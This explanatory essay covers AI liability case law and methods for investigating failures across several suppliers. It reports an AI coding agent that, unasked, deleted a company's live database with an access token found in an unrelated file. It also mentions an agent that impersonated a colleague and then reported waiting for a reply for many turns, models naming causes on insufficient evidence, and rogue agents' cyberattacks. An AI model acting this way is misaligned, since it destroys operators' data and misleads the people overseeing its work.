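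One lawsuit has tested the exception for suppliers that help with integration. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, she alleged that Google invented and first built the underlying model, and substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The last step in her argument, according to AI Laws, was that Google's model gave the chatbot the humanlike qualities that made it defective.

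The judge assumed these allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and did not find that Google had done any of this. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* takes the ruling as a warning to cloud and hardware suppliers in general. That reading seems too broad, because Google's alleged involvement went far beyond selling a standard service. If the hospital's model provider sold the same access to everyone, this exception probably wouldn't apply to it. If its engineers had helped the integrator design the urgency prompt, the patient would have a much better argument.

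*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests dividing an AI system into layers, from the hardware to the records of what the system did, and assigning liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer where it happened. This would work well for unannounced updates, since only the provider controls the model's version. It would help less when each layer works but the combination fails, as happened on Davis's production line.

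### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Federal laws against workplace discrimination apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024. In July 2024 she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that Workday's software had put protected groups at a disadvantage. She reasoned that Workday could be an agent because employers had allegedly handed it part of their hiring, and its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some people and rejecting others. She contrasted this with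 a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the employer makes the decision.

In *Algorithm as Agent*, the legal scholar Cheng-chi (Kirin) Chang argues that liability should depend on how much weight the vendor's output carries in a hiring decision. The output carries a lot of weight when software rejects people before anyone sees their applications. Software that only makes recommendations is a harder case, and Chang would look at how recruiters respond to them. If recruiters are free to disagree but almost never do, the vendor is still an agent. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

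An agent normally works under someone else's control, and Chang argues that Workday meets this test even though employers can't inspect its decision rules. Chang says that employers can override results, change the settings or cancel the contract, and that a right to control is enough even if nobody uses it. This is a reasonable reading of agency law, which already treats some professionals as agents although their clients can't direct their judgment. Chang also cites a California regulation from October 2025 that counts as an agent anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through automated systems.

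The case has grown but has not reached trial. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the age discrimination claim, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. FMG Law reports that in June 2026 the court also let disability claims proceed, based on allegations that the software may use signs of disability such as gaps in employment. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, and Chang expects a ruling on the evidence within the next few years.

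Even a final victory for Mobley wouldn't directly help the hospital's patient, because the theory depends on the word "agent" in employment laws. Such a victory would matter more to the integrator if the hospital also used the integrator's software to choose nurses.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

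In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a death involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* calls the verdict the first in the US to hold the company liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026).

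The jury heard a dispute about the driver's role that resembled the debate over moral crumple zones. McGee was plainly careless, but the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to rely too much on Autopilot. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that Judge Bloom's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Tesla had staged the footage. By dividing the fault, the jury could hold Tesla responsible without excusing McGee.

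Of the $243 million, $200 million was punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victims. The other $43 million or so was Tesla's 33% share of the compensation, which implies a total of about $130 million. Tesla doesn't have to pay McGee's share, because defendants in Florida generally pay only in proportion to their own fault.

This rule could cost the hospital's patient a lot of money. Suppose a jury assigned 50% of the blame for her hypothetical €900,000 loss to the integrator, 30% to the model provider and 20% to the hospital. If the integrator was bankrupt, she would lose €450,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect that sum from the other two. The nurse's mistake could also reduce what the integrator owed the patient, which the EU directive would not allow.

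*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm by generative AI, recommends joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users. Jurors might then assign some fault to an innocent company to make sure the victim gets paid, though the results suggest that they rarely would. However, in 24% of the records, blame shifted from the AI only to the victim, and joint and several liability wouldn't help in those cases.

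Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026 business groups asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to add features that aren't standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The appeal was still pending at the latest update, so the court could still overturn Tesla's 33% share of fault or the punitive award.

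### Companies whose AI makes false statements

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after flying. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for its chatbot, just as it is for the rest of its website. The ruling is final, but it comes from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts.

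The security expert Bruce Schneier (*AI and Liability*, 2026) thinks the same principle should apply everywhere. A company is liable when writers it employs publish something defamatory, and if using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace their staff with it. The comparison is persuasive about who should answer for the AI, but less helpful about when. Employers are usually liable for an employee's mistake only if the employee was careless, and it isn't clear what carelessness means for a model.

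A regional court in Munich avoided that problem because German law doesn't require fault for the order that two related publishers sought. They had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. When someone typed the name of one publisher's shop, Google itself suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary then answered "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies.

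The judgment, LG München I (2026), dates from 28 May, though most reports of it appeared in June. Under German law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages is usually liable only after somebody has alerted it to an obvious violation. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements for several reasons:

- They reorganised and evaluated the sources in new words.
- None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies.
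- Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared each summary with its sources.
- People can use a search engine without AI summaries, so the special protection for search engines wasn't needed.

Google argued that users know they should check AI output and can follow the links. The court replied that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't free its author from liability, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. It also pointed out that the publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims. This reasoning fits compound AI systems well, because a model can produce a false statement by combining accurate documents found by a retriever. In that case, only the company that runs the system can be held responsible.

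The ruling is narrower than many headlines suggested. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awarded no damages. It did not decide whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained in February and Google still had not compared the summary with its sources. The order is provisional, and Google planned to appeal, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

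In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging, since courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under different laws. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter.

An American court reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about him. In May 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had realised within about an hour and a half that the output was false, whereas the Munich publishers faced a summary that any customer might see and believe.

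### How settled these rulings are

| Case | Ruling | Stage reached | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Davis v. Komatsu* | Tennessee protects most component suppliers | Settled state law since 2001 | How the rule applies to AI models |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The airline answers for its chatbot | Final, in a small-claims tribunal | Whether higher courts will agree |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Tesla is 33% responsible | Jury verdict, under appeal | Whether the verdict and damages will stand |
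| Munich publishers v. Google | Google answers for its AI summaries | Provisional order, not final | Damages, and any duty before a complaint |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Google could be liable as a component supplier | Refusal to dismiss the claim | Whether the allegations were true |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Workday could be liable as the employers' agent | Claims allowed to proceed | Whether the software discriminated |

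The rulings in *Garcia* and *Mobley* still matter to companies, because a claim that survives this stage can force a defendant to hand over documents and make it more willing to settle. But neither ruling proves that a supplier would lose at trial.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing, as Air Canada did, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers all three organisations in the hospital example and any firm that fine-tuned the model. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) lists AB 316, agency law, product liability and contracts among the main influences on who pays when an AI agent does damage.

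AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't create a new right to compensation. The patient would still have to prove that somebody was negligent or that the software was defective, and that this made her illness worse. The integrator could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the hospital was more to blame. The law also doesn't determine how to divide the loss between a developer, a modifier and a user. It is most useful against a company that controls the whole system and has nobody else to blame, and much less useful for the problem of many hands.

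### Proposals for new US laws

In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. After two OpenAI models carried out such attacks in the summer, AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) called responsibility for an AI's independent actions an untested legal question.

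Criminal liability would not suit most errors in a system like the hospital's, because serious crimes usually require intent or recklessness. It could matter if a company knew that its agents were escaping from tests and carried on.

Two Senate bills from 2025 took opposite approaches to civil liability. The AI LEAD Act, by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would have let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. It would also have covered deployers that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have protected developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors used their products, if the developers published enough about how their models worked. The RISE Act's approach depends on the professional being able to catch the model's mistakes. If she has only 40 seconds to review each letter, the bill would mostly move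 the loss to her employer or the patient.

States are considering limits on liability too. A Florida bill would have protected makers of advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

### Errors that reasonable care cannot remove

Under negligence law, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. In a well-known formula from the judge Learned Hand, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

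$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of that harm. Under strict liability, the company's care makes no difference.

Negligence and strict liability differ most for errors that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. With quality gates and a targeted review, the hospital's workflow still left about 281 wrong urgencies a month. Suppose a court accepted those checks as reasonable, and one in 100 of the errors caused a lasting injury. About three patients a month would then bear their own losses under negligence law, while strict liability would make the companies pay for those losses.

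Strict liability can also encourage precautions a court would never think to require. Suppose the integrator's engineers knew of a test that would cost €30,000 a month and prevent one injury worth €50,000. Skipping the test would be negligent under Hand's formula, but the patient's lawyers might never learn of it. A company that paid for every injury would have a reason to run the test anyway. It would also have a reason to keep the software out of cancer clinics if the injuries there cost more than the software earned.

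On the other hand, strict liability for software alone could favour a more dangerous alternative. Suppose staff who sorted the letters by hand made 400 errors a month, and the law made the hospital pay only for careless ones. The software's price would have to cover every injury it caused, while the cost of manual sorting would include only injuries caused by carelessness, so the hospital might keep sorting by hand even though that hurt more people. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same rule to both methods, but they would then have to change medical negligence law too.

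American product liability, though called strict, often works much like negligence. A design counts as defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and a court that weighs the two is applying much the same test as Hand's formula. Software that made 281 errors a month but prevented many more might pass that test, and the injured patients would then get no compensation.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence as the main rule for large general-purpose models but extending it. Courts would allow some claims for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. They would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. The doctrine would help people who can't find out what went wrong inside a model. It would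 help the hospital's patient less, because a missorted letter looks like an ordinary mistake.

A compensation fund could pay her without deciding who was at fault. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites the US fund for vaccine injuries, which pays roughly 60% of its awards through settlements that make no finding about whether the vaccine caused the injury. It proposes using such funds alongside fault-based claims, because each company's share of the harm can be so hard to prove. But if every AI company paid the same levy, a careful integrator would gain nothing from its extra tests. The fund would have to charge more to companies whose products injured more people, which would again require tracing injuries to their source.

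Strict liability for the integrator that sells the finished product seems the better rule for physical injuries. The patient can't inspect the software or choose a safer version, but the integrator can improve it, insure against the remaining errors and include the cost in its price. The case is weaker for a model provider that sells the same model for thousands of uses, because it can't easily predict which of them will injure someone.

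## Investigating a failure across several suppliers

Whichever company pays for an injury, somebody still has to find out what went wrong, both to prevent a repeat and to settle what the companies owe one another. Suppose the invented hospital discovers that its software marked a letter about a suspected tumour as routine, so the patient saw a specialist six weeks late. The hospital, the integrator and the model provider each hold part of the record. An investigator could work through it in five steps:

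1. Preserve the logs and the software versions that were running.
2. Rebuild the sequence of events.
3. Find the first error.
4. Ask which later components or people could have stopped it.
5. Test each answer by running the case again with that part corrected.

The first step is urgent because logs expire and suppliers keep updating their software. The hospital should ask both companies the same day to suspend automatic deletion and keep the old versions available. Repairs can also destroy evidence. If the integrator rebuilds the search index before anyone copies it, nobody can check which guideline the old index would have returned.

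### Finding the first error

The first error often comes long before anyone could notice a problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An investigator who started from the end of the log would at first see only these reports.

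Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first error typically came about 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven of these. An AI model labelled the runs, and nobody has measured how closely human experts would agree with its labels, so the exact figures are provisional.

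The fault may also lie outside the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to rule out the test and the surrounding software before blaming an agent. Wang and colleagues found evidence supporting this advice in Who&When, a widely used collection of failed runs. In 26 of its 58 longer runs, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these failures.

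### Rerunning the case

A log can show that two things happened together, but not that one caused the other. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) therefore recommends that investigators restore the system to a point before the failure, change only the suspected cause, and let it run from there.

Suppose the hospital's log shows that the reader model left out the patient's weight loss and the retriever then found the wrong guideline. The integrator runs the case 100 times in each of three ways, with these invented results:

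| What the integrator corrects | Runs that mark the letter urgent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| The guideline only | 41 |
| The reader's output, with every later step run again | 93 |

The missing symptom looks like the main cause. It probably misled the retriever as well, since the retriever searches using the reader's facts. The first row matters because a model can give a different answer by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which rerunning failed cases with no correction repaired 6.9% of them. The integrator would have learned little if it had corrected one thing, run the case once and seen "urgent".

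The rerun also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies differed from the original run at 9 of the points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of the points when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed this, because they always agreed. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The differences never changed the final score in this experiment, which didn't use a language model, so it isn't clear how much they matter in practice.

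An integrator may be unable to repeat a run exactly if the model is on its provider's servers. It can then compare how often each version fails, as in the table. It also has to undo any changes the original run made outside the model before running the system again. For example, if an agent deleted a file, the integrator has to restore the file before testing corrected instructions, because otherwise the test starts from a situation that could never have occurred.

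Some systems need rebuilding before anyone can do this. *DoVer* (2025), a method that tests suspected causes by changing a step and continuing the run from there, took considerable engineering work to add to existing agent systems. The hospital can't rerun the nurse's step, but it could give similar letters to other nurses, with and without the original letter on the screen, and count how many notice the missing symptom.

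### Separating cause from blame

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a precise definition of a cause. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If one agent makes something up and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, the paper attributes the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then.

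In the hospital's case, an investigator using the first rule would pick the reader model, and one using the second might pick the nurse. The events are the same, but the second rule adds a judgment about whose job it was to catch the error. That judgment belongs in a separate part of the investigation. An investigator can establish that the nurse could have stopped the error, then ask whether she had enough time and could see the original letter. Otherwise, she might become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

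### What to log beforehand

None of this is possible without records that somebody decided to keep before the failure. The contracts should already require logs of each component's version, inputs and outputs, and of the nurse's changes. For each letter, the hospital and its suppliers should also record:

- one reference number that all three organisations use, with times from synchronised clocks
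- the prompt and settings of each component
- every action, the account or key that authorised it, and the result
- failed requests, retries and substitute responses
- what the nurse saw and how long she looked at it
- anything a rerun would need, such as a copy of the search index

Developers often keep only the outputs. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures in Who&When, which records outputs but not inputs, and judged that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them. They then collected 220 failures with full records. An AI investigator found the step that caused the failure in 30% of these, but in only 17% when the researchers hid the inputs and the system descriptions.

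Ordinary monitoring data is even less useful for this purpose. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) simulated workflows in which a component chose the wrong record early on and the mistake took effect several steps later. Given the full record of each run, five AI models found the original step in 34% to 97% of cases. Given only the fields that translate directly into two common logging standards, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, the models still detected nearly every failure but located at most 0.5% of the origins. The faults were artificial, and a company can add its own fields to a standard log. Still, the hospital could easily have the same problem if its log recorded that the retriever had found a guideline but not which one.

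Zhu and Pu also gave the models cases where the visible evidence was not enough to identify the cause. Two of the five models named a single cause every time, even when instructed to check whether the evidence was sufficient. An AI model may therefore give a confident diagnosis because someone asked for one, even if the evidence doesn't support it.

Full logs of referral letters contain a lot of private medical information, so the hospital would have to restrict who can read them. It could store the letters itself and let the suppliers keep only reference numbers, as long as an investigator could match the numbers to the letters.

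### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

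| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately travelling along the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
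| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ended; sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected her in plenty of time, so the first error was the classification. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It made the mistake worse by discarding an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label. Although she was walking steadily across the road, each new label made the software treat her as a new object with no history of movement.

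Four later safeguards could have helped. The first was emergency braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it programmed the software to wait one second before emergency braking while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no warning during that second. After it, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late to prevent it.

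The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, instead of delaying, would at best have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 18 mph. The real reduction would have been smaller because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

The second safeguard was Volvo's own automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

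The third safeguard was the operator, who looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road.

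The fourth was Uber's supervision of its operators. The company had recently cut the number in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras that filmed them. This operator had looked down for about a third of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there. The agency doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. That makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but "probable cause" can still sound like a verdict. The same facts would support a list that began with Uber's decisions, since distraction is a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that rarely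 needs help.

The legal outcome was harsher for the operator than for Uber. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, and in March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

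### The deleted PocketOS database

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The hosting company, Railway, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

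Both describe the same basic sequence. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided, without being asked, to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command. The volume turned out to hold live data, and Railway's system carried out the command immediately.

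The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, although some accounts give 25 April, the date of Crane's post. Crane wrote on a Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane, who had created it to manage web addresses, says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, including ones for a single project or environment, but admits that the process steered users towards one with full access. Both are partly right. A project token could have protected the live data if PocketOS kept that data in a separate project or environment, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe any ordinary token that could manage web addresses but not delete volumes.

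They also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and he had to restore a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says that the command only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane was wrong to describe the loss as permanent, but his conclusion was reasonable at the time because Railway hadn't been able to tell him for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible.

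Several changes would each have prevented the disaster or made it minor:

| Change | Who could have made it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Require a person to approve deletions | PocketOS, Cursor or Railway | No deletion, if the person noticed the danger |
| Limit what the token could do | PocketOS, if Railway offered a suitable token | No deletion of live data |
| Delay deletions sent by software for 48 hours, as the dashboard already did | Railway | PocketOS could have undone it in minutes |
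| Keep a recent backup with another company | PocketOS | A shorter outage |

Every row meets the test for a cause, so the test can't be used to decide who was most to blame. Railway has since made the third change, which looks the most valuable because it works regardless of what the agent was trying to do.

### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Many readers treated this reply as the explanation for the deletion.

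A language model writes such a reply like any other text, by producing a plausible continuation of the conversation. The conversation already included the rules, the delete command and a question from a customer who had just lost his data, so an apology was likely whatever had led to the deletion. The reply is useful evidence that the agent had instructions against destructive actions, but it can't show why they failed. Crane says the instructions match his own settings and Cursor's published ones.

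A better test would be to copy the test environment, replace the live database with a worthless one, and run the agent 100 times. Investigators could then change the credential problem, the wording of the rules, or the location of the token and see how often the agent still deletes the volume. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports doing this.

### Independent and interested investigators

Both accounts have some value, but each company describes its own choices more generously than the other's. Crane had lost data and contacted lawyers. Railway wanted to keep its customers, and Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's tools for agents. Even so, Railway's admission that the dashboard and the programming interface treated deletions differently is credible because it was embarrassing. Tom's Hardware had seen no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

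The NTSB also depended on companies for data, since Uber supplied the recordings and Volvo ran the simulation, but it could compare data from different sources. It checked Uber's figures against the separate recorders in the Volvo car, and the operator's account against her phone and the tablet. It also published Volvo's assumptions. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the agency its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That may well be true, but Uber had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the result which change mattered.

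### Using AI to find the cause

Reading long logs is slow. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the 184 failures in Who&When. The experts spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. Researchers therefore want AI models to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, a task called automated failure attribution.

| Test | Investigator | Right agent | Right step |
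|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | GPT-4o, best method for each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, shorter runs, October 2026 | Five recent commercial models | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Who&When, longer runs, October 2026 | The same five models | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all runs, October 2026 | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs, October 2026 | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The 2025 results were poor. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, but on the shorter runs it found the right step less often than random guessing, which was right 19% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did much better with simple instructions (second and third rows).

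*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked one of them, and the final count was wrong. DeFA correctly identified the second agent's step as the error because the table had contained the missing film.

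The highest scores come from Who&When Pro, which is an easier test in one respect. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the cause of each failure certain, but an inserted error can leave traces that make it easier to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that a simple word-counting program found 95% to 100% of the errors in two of the agent systems, even though it read each step separately and so couldn't have been diagnosing anything.

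Models trained on one system's labels learned a similar shortcut. The agents' written reasoning happened to stop at the error. When Xu and Gao added more text after it, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of models without this training fell by at most nine. DeFA doesn't train on the labels either, so its 80% may be mostly genuine, but it can't be expected to be as accurate on natural failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every score with a guess based only on a step's position, which would expose some of these shortcuts.

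The labels in the original Who&When are imperfect too. Besides the failures that the content filter caused, Wang and colleagues placed the first error earlier than the human label in 37 of 88 runs. Even an investigator that was always right might score well below 100%.

For a single injured patient, an AI investigator that identifies the faulty step about half the time can suggest what to test but can't settle a claim. Letting it rerun the system helped a little in tests by Chen and colleagues, raising the share of faulty steps identified correctly from 30.3% to 33.3%. An investigator is more useful across many failures, because some of its mistakes cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found that even the weak methods of 2025 correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. The hospital could use one to sort its 970 wrong urgencies a month and decide which component to repair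 first.

### Duties to report incidents

Outside investigators can examine only the failures they hear about. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to a national regulator, usually within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The provider must also tell the regulator before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. These duties cover only high-risk systems, so they will have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply.

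If the hospital's software is a medical device, the integrator would report a patient's injury under the EU's rules for medical devices, which already apply and have similar deadlines. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, under California's SB 53, certain critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The California law focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't cover a deleted booking database.

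Failures outside these laws reach the public mainly through the news and voluntary databases, which can be unreliable. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, reports significant data loss but does not mention that Railway recovered the data. Anyone using such entries to count AI disasters would overestimate the damage in this case.

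### Proposals for an independent investigation body

In 2017 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. Such a body could demand logs from every supplier, run old versions of their models and publish what it found. In the PocketOS case, it could have questioned all four companies and tested the agent.

The US tried something similar for computer security in 2022, when the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major attacks. The board couldn't compel companies to give evidence, some of its members worked for technology companies, and the government dismissed every member in January 2025. A board for AI would need stronger powers and more protection from politics. It would also need agreements with other countries, since a model provider may keep its logs abroad.

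Keeping such a body's reports out of court, as US law does for the NTSB, would encourage engineers to speak openly, but injured people would have to prove their claims with other evidence. Lawmakers could make that easier by protecting only the interviews and conclusions and leaving the original logs available to the courts.

A national body could not investigate every missorted letter. It would do better to choose failures that killed or seriously injured someone, involved several companies, or kept recurring in different places. The hospital would have to investigate the rest itself, using whatever logs its contracts entitled it to see.
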